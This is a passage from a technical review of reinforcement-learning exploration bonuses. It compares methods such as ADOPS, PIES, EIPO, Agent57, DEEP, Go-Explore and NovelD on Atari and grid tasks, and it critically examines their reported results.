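Going left is bad for the task, but its large bonus would have made it the most attractive choice. Going right is equally bad, but its bonus is too small to matter, so the training system doesn't change it. Going up is good for the task and needs a larger bonus to avoid looking worse than average.

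The method doesn't require episodes or a future-agnostic bonus, but its proof assumes exact value estimates and a learning algorithm that settles only on "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state would give a policy that the agent prefers under any mixture of the old and new policies. Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent algorithm would find such a change.

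The less realistic assumption is that values are exact. In the experiments ε was 0.0000001, surely much smaller than a value network's typical error. When a correction leaves a bad action only ε below the state's total, a small estimation error can reverse the order.

Even with accurate estimates, ADOPS at full strength can block exploration that would lead to more reward later. The task values describe the reward the agent gets with its current policy, so they can't include rewards that it doesn't yet know how to reach. If the agent has found a small reward, leaving it to explore looks bad for the task, and ADOPS lowers the bonus for leaving until staying looks better. The caterpillar on its weed, for example, would get no help from a bonus for visiting the bush.

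### The test in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Forbes and colleagues compared these methods in *Montezuma's Revenge*, using PPO and an RND bonus. They divided the task reward by 1,000 instead of clipping it. They ran most methods 20 times, but ran each version of GRM 10 times and each version of PBIM only once.

None of the earlier optimality-preserving methods beat plain RND. PBIM never scored a point, with or without normalisation. It later subtracts each bonus it gives, and the amount subtracted grows with the delay. With a bonus discount factor of 0.99, a bonus from the first step of a 4,500-step episode grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁹. In the DoorKey experiment, where episodes lasted at most 640 steps, the largest possible factor was about 620. The enormous penalties in *Montezuma's Revenge* led the agent to stand still and stop exploring.

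GRM avoids this explosion if the delay is short. Forbes and colleagues tried a range of delays, with one run each, and found that D = 1 worked best. Even so, GRM scored significantly lower than plain RND, both with normalisation (p = 0.009) and without it (p = 0.031). (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good.) PIES, which preserves the best policy by fading the bonus to zero, also ended below RND, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

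All the versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than RND. The best was ADOPES, which starts with the original bonus and phases in the correction during training. Forbes and colleagues introduced it because the value estimates are much less accurate early on. Phasing in the correction also gives the agent time to explore before the correction can hold it back.

They report a significant improvement over RND only for ADOPES (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence because they tested three versions. If each had a 5% chance of appearing significantly better or worse than RND by luck, the chance that at least one would do so could be as high as 15%. The evidence for improvement over PIES is much stronger, with p < 0.0001 for all three. But PIES had done worse than RND, and all these results come from one game.

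Some of ADOPS's advantage over RND may also come from having a smaller bonus, since ADOPS lowers the bonus for some actions. A version of ADOPES with half the usual bonus weight learned faster than the others, and Forbes and colleagues conclude that the standard weight was probably too high. They don't report testing plain RND with half the weight.

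## How should the weight on the bonus change during training?

A fixed bonus weight β has to work for all of training, although the agent needs the bonus most before it finds the task reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* reports that, in the invisible-path task with a small penalty for wrong steps, agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, while agents with one first reached it within a few thousand. After that, they still had to learn to reach it reliably, but they no longer needed the bonus to discover the reward. The weight stayed at 0.03 throughout training. At 0.1, training collapsed for both networks tested.

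The designer can lower β on a fixed schedule, or let the training system adjust it according to how well the agent does.

### Fading the bonus on a schedule

The simplest schedule lowers the weight in a straight line from β₀ to zero over T steps:

β(t) = β₀ × (1 − t/T).

Lowering β during training shortens distraction considerably. In the earlier example of the workshop and the gallery, an agent with β = 1 stayed in a gallery of a million states for 100 million steps. If β instead falls to zero over those 100 million steps, the agent leaves after about 38 million, because the count-based bonus shrinks both as β falls and as visit counts rise.

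The drawback of lowering the weight is that late discoveries earn a smaller bonus. After 90 million steps, the weight is down to 0.1, so even a state the agent has never seen earns no more than a step in the workshop. If a path to a much larger reward first opens at that point, the bonus is too small to get the agent to explore it.

### What PIES guarantees

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) used this idea to build a method with a guarantee, called policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES). They designed it for advice, an extra reward for actions that a person or program recommends. An earlier method had turned advice into a potential that changes during training, and its inventors claimed that this left the best policy unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the claim was wrong, because the agent has to correct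 its values for the latest potential, not the initial one. With the right correction, the best policy did stay unchanged, but good advice now slowed learning.

PIES does not change the task reward. Like the agent with separate values in the Cliff Walking and Taxi tests, a PIES agent learns Q from the task and U from the extra reward, here the advice, and picks the action with the highest Q + κU. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode, reaching zero after C episodes. From then on, the agent is an ordinary learner on the original task, and the advice affects only the estimates the agent starts from. Any guarantee the learning algorithm normally has applies again.

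In a 2 × 2 grid, Behboudian and colleagues rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal, and PIES still found the best policy. Good advice sped up learning slightly there and more clearly in a 20 × 20 grid and in cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. But the researchers chose C to suit the advice. In the 2 × 2 grid, the best setting was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who adds a novelty bonus usually doesn't know in advance whether novelty will lead to the task reward. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also objects that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and drop good advice too soon.

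The guarantee is also of little use if the bonus ends before the agent finds the task reward. Suppose an agent in the chain of 20 choices has learned the first 15 when κ reaches zero. It has never earned any task reward, so Q is zero everywhere and doesn't favor those 15 choices over any others. The agent's chance of success is back to 1 in 1,048,576 per attempt.

Forbes and colleagues point out that earlier tests of PIES included no environment where the agent needed the bonus to find task rewards consistently. *Montezuma's Revenge* is such an environment, and PIES performed worse than plain RND by the end of their experiment there.

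### Requiring the exploring policy to match the best task score

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* replaces the schedule with a rule that responds to the agent's results. Its method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), starts from a constrained problem:

maximise J_mixed(π), subject to J_task(π) = the highest possible J_task.

Here J_task(π) is the expected task return of policy π, and J_mixed(π) is its expected return when β times the bonus is added to the task reward. If an algorithm could solve this problem exactly, the bonus would only break ties between policies that are equally good for the task.

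A standard technique, the Lagrangian, turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable multiplier α, which can't be negative:

minimise over α, maximise over π: J_mixed(π) + α × [J_task(π) − highest J_task].

The highest J_task doesn't depend on π, so for a given α the policy simply maximises the return from this reward:

(1 + α) × task reward + β × bonus.

Dividing the whole expression by 1 + α doesn't change which policy is best, and it makes the effective bonus weight β/(1 + α), so a larger α means less exploration. With β = 1, the effective weight is 1 when α is 0, 0.5 when α is 1 and 0.1 when α is 9. EIPO can lower the weight below β but can't raise it above that, and no finite α removes the bonus completely.

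### How EIPO sets the multiplier

Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so EIPO estimates it by training a second policy. The mixed policy learns from the task reward and the bonus, while the task policy is there to earn as much task reward as possible. Training alternates between them:

1. The mixed policy plays the game, and the training system uses this experience to improve the task policy.
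2. When the objective stops improving, they swap roles. The task policy plays, and the training system improves the mixed policy.
3. When that stops helping too, the training system updates α and returns to the first step.

Switching after every round of training worked worse, probably because neither policy had enough time to learn. The method also assumes that the two policies behave similarly, since each learns from the other's games. As in PPO, clipping limits how far one policy can move away from the other in an update.

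The update of the multiplier is

α ← α − η × [J_task(mixed policy) − J_task(task policy)],

where η is a small step size (the paper calls it β). If the mixed policy earns 8 points and the task policy earns 10, the bracket is −2, so α rises and the bonus counts for less. If the mixed policy earns 12, α falls and the bonus counts for more.

If the task policy were perfect, the bracket could never be positive, because no other policy could do better on the task. The weight on exploration can therefore rise only when the task policy is imperfect, for example when the mixed policy has found a reward that the task policy hasn't yet learned to collect.

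### The corridor experiment

The paper first tested EIPO on a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor along the bottom. The agent saw only the 5 × 5 area around itself and earned a reward of 1 point for every step it spent at the goal. Each episode began with objects scattered at random along the corridor, which kept the RND bonus there from running out.

Over five runs, the RND agents earned less task reward than agents without a bonus, because they kept going to the corridor. The EIPO agents earned the most, slightly more than the agents without a bonus, possibly because some agents without a bonus never reached the goal.

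The multiplier α fell during roughly the first 500,000 frames, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million frames. So the agent explored first and then concentrated on the task, as the designers intended. The early fall is a little puzzling, because the true difference in task reward between the two policies is zero while neither earns any. Part of the fall may come from errors in estimating that difference.

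### Results on 61 Atari games

The larger experiment covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method on each. Most runs lasted about 49 million frames, but those in *Montezuma's Revenge* lasted twice as long. The main measure was the probability of improvement, which is how often a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of another on the same game, averaged over the games, with a tie counted as half a win.

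Across all the games, RND's probability of beating PPO without a bonus was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so the bonus made no consistent difference. EIPO's probability of beating PPO without a bonus was 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67), and its probability of beating RND with a linearly fading weight was 0.59. These numbers measure how often a method wins, whatever the margin.

The next table shows average scores in five of the games. The third method is RND with the task reward divided by the spread of its running total. The fading and EIPO agents also used this normalisation.

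| Game | No bonus | RND | RND, normalised task reward | Fading weight | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

In *James Bond*, normalising the task reward undid the damage from the bonus without any change in its weight. EIPO's advantage is much clearer in *Star Gunner*. In *Gopher*, EIPO did slightly worse than PPO and far worse than plain RND, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that EIPO matched or outperformed PPO in every game.

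The paper also checks whether EIPO does well in games where the bonus helps. For the 30 games in which RND beat PPO, it subtracts the score of random play from every method's score, then divides each result by PPO's. The average is 436 for EIPO and 385 for RND, but nearly all of this comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where PPO's average score was 0.2. The medians are more informative. They are 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for RND, with overlapping confidence intervals. The comparison favors RND because the experimenters picked games in which it had done well.

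### Was it the changing weight?

The experimenters tested whether a well-chosen fixed weight could match EIPO by training RND with five different weights on each of six games. No weight worked consistently across the games, and EIPO outperformed RND even when they tuned RND's weight for each game. The paper concludes that the weight has to change during training.

In the same sweep, RND did substantially better in *James Bond* with a weight of 23, which made the bonus about as large as the task reward. It had done badly in the main experiment with a weight of 1, so the poor score doesn't seem to come from the bonus drawing the agent away from the task. The same balance between bonus and task reward lowered the score in *Yars' Revenge*. The paper describes the relationship between weight and performance as not intuitive.

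The multiplier α may also have changed too little to explain EIPO's success. It started at 0.5, with a step size of 0.005, and the training system clipped the difference in returns to between −0.05 and 0.05. Taken literally, these settings let α change by at most 0.00025 per update. Most runs had 3,000 rounds, and α could change at most every second round, so it had to stay between 0.125 and 0.875. This kept the effective weight between 0.53 and 0.89 of β. If the clip applied to the whole step rather than to the difference in returns, α could change 200 times as much per update.

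The changing weight isn't the only possible explanation, since EIPO also trains each of its two policies on games played by the other. Measured against PPO, a rival method that kept the mixed policy close to a task policy without constraining task return did no better than RND with a normalised task reward. The paper presents this as evidence that the constraint is essential.

The evidence for adapting the weight includes cases that a fading weight can't handle. α rose over time in most games, but fell in some. In *Carnival*, the score jumped near the end of training as α fell, so the added exploration apparently helped late in the run. EIPO averaged 5,534 points in that game, compared with 4,791 for the fading weight.

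### The curiosity module and later criticism

EIPO gave less consistent gains with the curiosity module than with RND. The experimenters tried this combination on six games, keeping the same starting α and step size. In *Kaboom!*, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, which produces a large prediction error and so a large bonus for dying. EIPO reduced the resulting loss of score but didn't eliminate it. In *Enduro*, a racing game, the bonus conflicted strongly with the task, and EIPO did poorly because it could not switch the bonus off. EIPO did well there with RND as the bonus.

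On simulated robot control tasks, EIPO, RND and plain PPO reached about the same final performance. The task reward is usually frequent in these tasks, so a bonus adds little.

Forbes and colleagues object that EIPO doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same and that it needs extra networks and computation. EIPO's exact constraint would rule out any policy that is worse for the task, but the working algorithm only approximates it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they compared their own method, ADOPS, with PIES, PBIM and GRM but not with EIPO, so the results don't show whether ADOPS works better than EIPO.

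### Training a family of policies

Another approach is to train policies with several weights at once. Badia and colleagues introduced it in *Never Give Up* (2020), and Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a family of policies with different bonus strengths and discount factors. Policy i maximises the expected value of

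Σ γᵢᵗ × (task reward + βᵢ × bonus),

where the sum runs over time steps t. A policy with a large βᵢ explores widely, while one with βᵢ = 0 learns only the task. The designer no longer has to find a single β that suits every game, but still has to decide how much each policy should play.

*Agent57*, which Badia and colleagues published later the same year, automated that decision with a bandit. This is an algorithm for the slot-machine problem from the section on count-based bonuses. Each policy is a machine, and the payout is the task return from an episode with that policy. A common rule is to choose the policy with the highest

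average recent return + c × √(ln N / nᵢ),

where N is the number of recent episodes, nᵢ is how many of them used policy i, and c sets how readily the bandit tries policies it has rarely used. The average has to favour recent episodes because the policies keep learning.

Suppose three policies have bonus weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. While all three score zero, the bandit tries them equally often. If the third finds a reward and averages 100 points, the bandit picks it more often. If the first then learns from the third's experience to collect the reward without detours and averages 150, the bandit moves to the first. It can shift back later if an exploratory policy finds something better.

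In 2020, Agent57 became the first agent to score above the human benchmark in all 57 games of a standard Atari set. It is hard to tell from this result how much the bandit contributed, because the agent combined it with many other techniques.

### A separate weight for each state

Nguyen and Nguyen object that EIPO and Agent57 don't adapt the weight to the agent's current state. An agent may know one part of the environment well and still need to explore another. Their method, ACWI, trains a small network to predict a weight b(s) for each state s, and the agent learns from

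task reward + 0.001 × b(s) × bonus.

A network sets the weight b(s) for each state, within a range of 0.1 to 2. It learns to maximise the correlation between the weighted bonus and the task return the agent earned from that point on, so it raises the weight in states where novelty tends to precede success. A mild penalty pulls each weight towards 1.

ACWI was tested with the curiosity module on five MiniGrid tasks, with five runs each, against five fixed weights and PPO without a bonus. In the four tasks with doors, most of which also have keys, ACWI learned faster early on and varied less between runs. It had no clear advantage in the fifth task, an empty room, where its weights hardly moved from their starting values.

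Nguyen and Nguyen attribute this to the rarity of reward in the empty room. Until the agent reaches the goal, every return is zero, so the bonus has nothing to correlate with. But the other four tasks also reward only success. It may matter more that the empty room has no keys or doors, so novelty is no more useful in one place than in another.

The comparison with fixed weights may also be flawed. The paper does not make clear whether the factor of 0.001 applied to those weights, which ranged from 0.1 to 2. If it didn't, even ACWI's largest weight was one-fiftieth of the smallest fixed weight, and ACWI might have done better simply because its bonus was small.

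In two of the tasks, most of the weights had dropped close to the minimum by the end of training. The paper interprets this as a shift from exploration to the task. However, the network is trained on a correlation, which stays the same if every weight is halved, so its training didn't directly favor lowering them all. The weights may have dropped because by then the agent mostly met novelty when something had gone wrong. The bonus also doesn't fade to zero, because the training system rescales it in every batch and the weight never drops below 0.1.

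*SuS* (2026) also learns weights during training, but these weights balance two parts of the bonus against each other, not the bonus against the task. One part encourages the agent to keep to a coherent strategy, and the other rewards it for reaching new strategic situations.

### When is it safe to stop exploring?

All these methods need some sign that the agent has explored enough. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends building this sign into the bonus, so that the bonus for each part of the environment fades by itself once the agent has learned how that part works. The table compares this approach with the others in two situations. In the second, the agent has found a small reward but not a much larger one.

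| Method | Sign that exploration can stop | Before any task reward | Small reward found, large one hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus that fades by itself | The environment has become predictable | Exploration continues while there is something to learn | Exploration continues, including where it is useless |
| Linear decay, PIES | A set amount of training has passed | The weight falls anyway | The weight falls anyway |
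| EIPO | The mixed policy earns less than the task policy | Both earn zero, so the weight should stay put | Exploring costs task reward, so the weight falls |
| Agent57 | Policies with a small β score higher | All policies tie, so the bandit tries them all | The bandit favours the small reward but sometimes tries other policies |
| ACWI | Novelty in this state hasn't preceded success | The weights stay near their starting values | The weights favour states that lead to the small reward |

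EIPO, Agent57 and ACWI all evaluate exploration by the task rewards the agent has already earned, so they can treat a small reward as the best one available, like the caterpillar that stays on its weed. Agent57 is partly protected because it keeps trying policies with a large β. But its bandit scores each episode separately, so a policy gets no credit for finding a route that leads to reward only in later episodes.

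An adaptive weight can also change faster than the agent can learn. In the EIPO experiments, the value network struggled to fit returns that included a constantly changing α, so the researchers trained it on returns without α as an approximation. According to Bahrpeyma, the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stable the learner remains is unresolved.

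## Does it help to explore with one policy and do the task with another?

A designer can train two policies instead of adjusting the weight on the bonus. An exploration policy pursues the bonus and collects experience, and a task policy learns from that experience using only the task reward. The designer then deploys only the task policy. EIPO also uses a pair of policies, but mainly to set the weight on the bonus.

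With separate policies, the bonus can't change what the task policy is trained to maximise, however large β is. But it still determines what data that policy learns from, so the agent can waste training time on useless novelty. In the earlier example, an exploration policy that never left the gallery would collect no data from the workshop.

### Taking turns within an episode

*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* divides each episode into up to eight parts and randomly picks either the exploration policy or the task policy to act in each part. Both learn from a shared replay buffer, so when the exploration policy finds a reward, the task policy can immediately start learning how to reach it. The paper also tested strict alternation and a learned schedule, but neither consistently beat random choice.

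The paper introduces its own bonus, successor feature control. For each state s, a network estimates ψ(s), the discounted sum of the features the agent can expect to see from there on. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

‖ψ(s′) − ψ(s)‖².

It is large when one step greatly changes what the agent is likely to see later, as at a doorway between two rooms.

The main test of distraction took place in DeepMind Lab, a 3D simulator. The agent started between two corridors, one containing apples worth 0.05 each and the other a single reward of 1 at its far end. The scheduled agent learned to reach the large reward in all three runs. Agents that added a curiosity or RND bonus to the task reward did not learn this reliably, nor did an agent without a bonus, because they were repeatedly drawn to the apples. Scheduling also improved the results with the curiosity and RND bonuses, so the new bonus doesn't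 explain the whole benefit.

The distraction in this test came from the task reward, not from novelty. An agent that maximises the sum of both rewards has to give up apples to explore the other corridor, whereas the exploration policy ignores apples and so loses no reward by going there.

Scheduling helped less in a maze of four rooms with a single reward at the end. An agent trained on the sum of the task reward and the curiosity bonus solved it in one of three runs, while the scheduled version never did. Scheduling didn't help RND either. Until the agent finds the reward, the task policy has nothing to learn from, so about half of each episode goes to more or less random actions. With successor feature control, however, scheduling raised the number of successful runs to three out of three. The paper suggests that this bonus brought the agent to doorways, and the task policy's random actions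 then took it into the next room.

### Choosing each action with both policies

Whitney and colleagues let both policies influence every action. Their method, Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies (DEEP), chooses an action with probability proportional to

π_task(a|s) × π_explore(a|s).

Suppose the task policy goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, while the exploration policy goes left 10% of the time and right 90%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.08 for left and 0.18 for right, so the agent goes right 69% of the time. If the task policy went right only 1% of the time, the agent would go right about 8% of the time. DEEP therefore rarely tries actions that the task policy has almost ruled out, however novel they are. To keep the task policy varied in control tasks, Whitney and colleagues train it with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that favours policies with some randomness.

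In a test for bias on a 40 × 40 grid, each agent received 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy, so it already had examples of reaching the goal. An agent without a bonus quickly learned the best route and stopped exploring. An agent with a bonus added to its reward kept exploring instead of settling on the route. DEEP's task policy learned the route as quickly as the agent without a bonus, even though DEEP explored far more than either other agent during training.

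Whitney and colleagues then ran tests on four simulated control tasks, each in its original form and in a version that was harder to explore. In the harder walking task, for example, the robot started on the floor and earned the speed part of its reward only at the target speed. Over eight runs per task, adding a bonus to the reward hurt performance in two of the original tasks and made little difference in the other two. In the harder versions, it helped in two and hurt in two. DEEP did at least as well as the agent without a bonus in all the original tasks and learned much faster in the harder ones.

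Using separate policies may not explain all of DEEP's gains. DEEP also includes the recalculated bonuses and faster exploration updates described earlier, and it treats untried actions as promising. Giving a single policy two value functions did not help, but that test did not show how much each of these features contributed.

Two further tests used a long hallway. In the first, which had a reward of at most 0.1 near the start and a reward of 1 at the far end, soft actor-critic alone settled on the near reward, while DEEP found the far one. In the second, the only goal was a tiny area near the start, and soft actor-critic found it sooner than DEEP because random movements kept the agent nearby.

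### Learning entirely from the exploration policy's data

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, separate exploring from doing the task more strictly. The exploration policy takes every action during training and learns from the task reward plus β times the bonus. The task policy acts only during evaluation.

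They tested this in the deep-sea grid, where novelty leads towards the goal, and in a hallway where it may not. In the hallway, the agent earns 1 when it first reaches the goal and another 1 each time it stays there for ten steps. It loses 0.01 each time it moves right or stays in place. Some versions have empty squares beyond the goal, which attract an agent that seeks novelty.

The table shows average task returns with a count-based bonus and β = 1. The averages cover all of training, so they reflect both how quickly the agent learned and how well it did in the end. A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, trained the exploration policy in every case.

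| Task | One A2C policy | Separate A2C task policy | Separate PPO task policy | Separate DQN task policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sea, 14 × 14 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Deep sea, 20 × 20 | 0.74 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Deep sea, 24 × 24 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Hallway, goal at 20, 20 squares beyond | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.12 |
| Hallway, goal at 30, none beyond | −0.33 | 0.55 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
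| Hallway, goal at 30, 30 squares beyond | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

Schäfer and colleagues report that separate task policies needed up to 40% fewer episodes than the best single-policy agents in some tasks, but no version was consistently better. The separate A2C policy had a higher average than the single A2C policy in four of the 11 tasks, a lower average in six and the same average in one.

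They also varied β from 0.01 to 100. In a 10 × 10 deep-sea grid, the separate A2C and DQN policies came close to the best possible return at almost every value. In a hallway with the goal at square 10 and ten more squares beyond it, no method learned much when β was very large or very small, and separation made the A2C and PPO policies only slightly more robust to the choice of β. Separation therefore protected the task policy well from a badly chosen β in the grid, where novelty led to the goal, but gave little protection in the hallway, where it mattered most.

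The likely reason is that exploration gives the task policy few examples of staying at the goal. In the hallway, many agents learned to reach the goal but then moved back and forth instead of staying there. Staying brings a small penalty at every step and a reward only after ten steps, so exploration policies rarely discover that it is worthwhile.

### When the two policies drift apart

An A2C or PPO policy normally learns from its own actions. If the data comes from another policy, the training system has to correct for the difference, which researchers call off-policy correction. The usual technique, importance sampling, multiplies the effect of each example by

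ρ = π_task(a|s) / π_explore(a|s).

If the task policy takes an action 90% of the time and the exploration policy takes it 30% of the time, each example of it gets a weight of 3 in the update. If the exploration policy takes it only 0.1% of the time, the weight is 900. In 1,000 visits to that state, the action would appear once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it wouldn't appear at all. The update would either depend heavily on one or two examples or ignore the action the task policy takes most often.

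Schäfer and colleagues observed such swings in the 14 × 14 deep-sea grid, and some coincided with sudden drops in the task policy's return. Limiting the size of the weights gave similar results.

Q-learning needs no such weights when it updates from single steps, because it can estimate an action's value whichever policy chose it. But its estimates are unreliable for actions that are rare in the data. The DQN version was the best overall in the deep-sea grids, yet its average return with the count-based bonus was negative in every hallway. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* also uses Q-learning without correction, but its updates add up rewards over five steps. The exploration policy may have chosen some of the actions in those steps, which can distort the task values a little.

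Schäfer and colleagues also trained the exploration policy on the bonus alone, which made the two policies diverge further. In the 10 × 10 deep-sea grid, the task policy still solved the task, although the exploration policy never earned high returns. In a hallway with the goal at position 20, the task policy performed worse. Penalizing differences between the two policies, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, made returns more stable.

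This remedy loses some of the benefit of separating the policies. If the penalty applies to the task policy, the deployed policy is again trained to do something besides the task. If it applies only to the exploration policy, the agent can't explore far from what the task policy already does.

### A decoupled agent that scored zero

The second problem may explain a poor result in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. The paper adapted Schäfer and colleagues' method to RND and PPO to compare it with EIPO. In the 30 games where RND beat PPO, the decoupled agent averaged 1.54 on the PPO-relative scale described earlier, compared with 385 for RND.

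Again, *Montezuma's Revenge* accounts for almost all of the gap, because the decoupled agent scored 0 there. Its median of 1.00 is much closer to RND's 1.22, and it outscored RND in *Venture*, another hard-exploration game, by 1,439 points to 1,150. Still, it scored lower than RND in 23 of the 30 games, so the weakness wasn't limited to one game. In 30 of the remaining games, the decoupled agent scored higher than RND in 23, but it had the advantage of a normalised task reward.

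The adaptation penalised the exploring policy for differing from the task policy. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the task policy has nothing to learn from until the agent finds a reward, so the penalty may have kept the exploring policy close to one that had learned nothing. Schäfer and colleagues had tested this penalty as an optional remedy, at several strengths, but only on small grids. They had also trained their exploration policies with A2C because they found it more robust than PPO. The result is good evidence against this combination of RND, PPO and a KL penalty, but it is little evidence about methods such as DEEP, which learn from a replay buffer and train the exploration policy on the bonus alone.

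### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

An agent can also fail to explore because it can't get back to the places worth exploring. *Go-Explore* (2019) and its successor, *First return, then explore* (2020), identify two forms of this problem.

Detachment means losing track of a promising area. Suppose an agent explores 200 steps into the left of two corridors, then spends many episodes in the right one. A bonus remains beyond the point it reached on the left, but the agent has used up most of the bonus along the way. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at that point is discounted to 0.13 at the start of the corridor. The policy may also no longer be able to retrace the route, so the agent may never go back.

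Derailment means that the agent's own exploration prevents it from getting back. Suppose the route has 100 choices between two actions, and one mistake ends the attempt. An agent that knows the route but acts at random 10% of the time gets through in 0.6% of attempts. If it acts at random 1% of the time, it gets through in 61% of attempts, but it hardly explores once it arrives.

Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of the different states it has reached and how it reached them. It repeats four steps:

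1. Choose a state from the archive.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there.
4. Add any new states to the archive, along with shorter routes to old ones.

A second phase turns the best routes into a policy that can cope with randomness.

The archive groups similar states into cells. According to *TopoExplore* (2026), which adds a topological score to the method, Go-Explore chooses cells partly by how often it has seen them, chosen them, and chosen them since they last led to a new cell. Counts therefore still guide exploration, but they decide where it starts instead of being added to the reward.

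*Go-Blend behavior and affect* (2021) describes Go-Explore's performance in Atari games as previously unmatched. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 8,152 for RND. When its cells included human knowledge about the game, it averaged more than 650,000. With such knowledge, it also averaged almost 60,000 points in *Pitfall!*, where RND never found a positive reward.

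These comparisons favour Go-Explore because it could return to a state in ways that an ordinary agent can't. It either restores a saved state of the simulator or, if the same actions always have the same results, replays the actions that led there. Restoring takes no steps in the environment, but a robot in a real kitchen can't do it. Replaying uses up part of the episode. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the chosen state is 900 steps away, only 100 steps remain for exploration. *TopoExplore* calculates that on an open two-dimensional grid, an agent that has to start over every T steps can reach at most 2T² + 2T + 1 squares, or 20,201 for T = 100.

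*First return, then explore* also tests a version that trains a policy to return to stored states, so it can handle randomness during the search. The policy must learn a reliable route back, a difficulty that restoring a saved state avoids.

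## How can a bonus be limited to novelty that matters for the task?

Go-Explore scored far higher in *Montezuma's Revenge* when its cells included human knowledge about the game. A designer can put the same kind of knowledge into a bonus by choosing which differences make a state count as new, and over what period novelty is measured.

### One room, three ways of counting

Suppose an agent is in a room of 100 squares, one of which holds a key. A lamp flickers at random, so almost every image differs slightly from all earlier ones. The bonus is 1/√n, where n is how many times the agent has met the same image, the same position or the same answer to the question "does the agent have the key?" The table shows the total bonus over the first 100 steps.

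| What the bonus counts | Stand still | Visit every square, leave the key | Visit every square, take the key halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Positions | 18.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Having the key or not | 18.6 | 18.6 | 25.5 |

If the bonus counts images, the agent earns as much by watching the lamp as by exploring. Counting positions instead rewards the agent for moving around, but not for taking the key. Only a description that includes whether the agent has the key rewards progress on the task.

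A drawback of that description is that the agent gets no bonus for moving closer to the key, so it has to find the key by luck. If the key is in a chest, the agent must open the chest to get it, but it receives no bonus for doing so because opening the chest changes nothing that the bonus counts.

*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compares bonuses based on different parts of the observation in MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on the dungeon game *NetHack*. Each observation contains a map, a list of statistics and a text message such as "the wall is solid rock". The statistics include a clock, so no observation repeats within an episode, and a bonus based on counts of whole observations performed poorly. A bonus based only on the agent's position worked very well on nine navigation tasks but failed on all seven tasks that required a skill,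 such as using a magical object. A bonus based only on the messages worked very well on the skill tasks but poorly on navigation.

The designer therefore has to know something about the task to choose the description. Methods that try to filter out noise automatically don't fully remove this need. Hou and colleagues observe that most of them require either strong assumptions about the state space or massive amounts of data.

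### NovelD: paying at the border

A global bonus measures novelty over all of training, while an episodic bonus measures it only within the current episode. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Stanton and Clune with first making this distinction. Their bonus was 1 for a state the agent had not yet explored in the current episode and 0 otherwise.

NovelD, short for "novelty difference", uses both periods. When the agent moves from s to s′,

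bonus = max(novelty(s′) − α × novelty(s), 0)

if this is its first visit to s′ in the episode, and 0 otherwise. Novelty here is the RND error, which is global. The constant α is usually 0.5, according to *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022).

Suppose the error is 0.2 in familiar states and 0.8 in new ones. With α = 0.5, the agent receives a bonus of 0.7 for stepping from a familiar state to a new one, 0.4 for stepping between new states and 0.1 for stepping between familiar ones. With α = 1, as in the original version, it receives 0.6 for the first kind of step and no bonus for the other two. The agent is not penalized for stepping back, so without the first-visit rule it could keep returning to the same new state and collect the bonus each time.

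*BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the method under its earlier name, points out that this bonus fades as the agent explores, because both errors shrink. A bonus for large changes in the agent's features doesn't fade. Opening a door, for example, changes the features as much the thousandth time as the first. The agent can therefore keep earning the bonus, and its final policy may not be the best for the task.

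Zhang and colleagues tested NovelD on 12 difficult MiniGrid tasks, with four runs of 120 million steps each. It solved all 12, while plain RND solved two. Since NovelD measures novelty with RND's error, the improvement must come largely from how it uses that error.

When Henaff and colleagues (2022) removed the first-visit rule from NovelD and the episodic parts from two similar methods, all three methods failed to learn a MiniGrid task that they had solved with those parts in place.

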